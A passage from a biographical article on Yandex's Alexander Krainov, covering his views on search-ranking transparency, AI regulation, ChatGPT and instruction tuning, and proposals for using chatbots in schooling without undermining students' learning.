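A search engine's developers can't avoid judging pages, because they have to choose what the ranking should reward. A formula that favours popular pages will produce different results from one that favours expert ones. Krainov seems to have recognised this, because he guaranteed that all new rules would be public and that Yandex would explain the algorithm's targets and the factors it used. Full openness would also show spammers how to climb the rankings. It is unclear whether he could keep such a promise, because neither of his biographies lists Search among his responsibilities.

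In AI Alliance Russia's account of the panel, Krainov gives no opinion on state regulation, though Nikita Kardashin of the software company Naumen warns that too many rules could leave Russian companies behind Chinese ones. Krainov's work on the ethics code suggests that he sees some value in voluntary rules, but it does not show whether he would oppose binding ones.

His opinion of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, is also unknown. None of the 42 questions in the white paper he edited is about such a system or about people losing control of AI. The paper covers more everyday risks, such as bias, surveillance and lost jobs.

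### ChatGPT and education

Krainov spoke to ITMO.NEWS about ChatGPT at the meetup on 28 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot. He predicted that within a year its abilities would no longer surprise anyone, and that it would eventually change people's lives as much as the internet had. Chatbots did soon become ordinary, as he expected, and Yandex put YandexGPT into Alice less than two months later. But people continued to be surprised, because newer models kept doing things that earlier ones could not.

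Krainov said OpenAI was the first to let users simply explain to a model what they needed, and he attributed much of the improvement in quality to text editors. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, as if completing a list. To correct this, people write good answers to many sample requests, and developers train the model further on those examples.

Krainov was most interested in using generative networks for teaching. He said that ideally every pupil would have a separate teacher for each subject, working at the pupil's own pace. Human teachers are too expensive for that, but generative networks could make it possible, at least for younger children.

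In an undated talk at a Russian conference on detecting plagiarism, summarised by Astana Hub, Krainov said that students who copy ready-made answers learn less and lose the habit of thinking critically. He doubted that lectures about honesty would stop them and proposed changing the AI services instead. For example, a chatbot could explain the reasoning, show similar examples and lead the student towards a conclusion before giving the answer.

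A student in a hurry can get around this proposal by opening a different chatbot. Krainov's other proposal avoids this problem. He expected schools and universities to split their teaching into two parts, with students learning to use AI in one and training their minds without it in the other. He compared the second part to physical exercise, which people still need even though they have cars and lifts.
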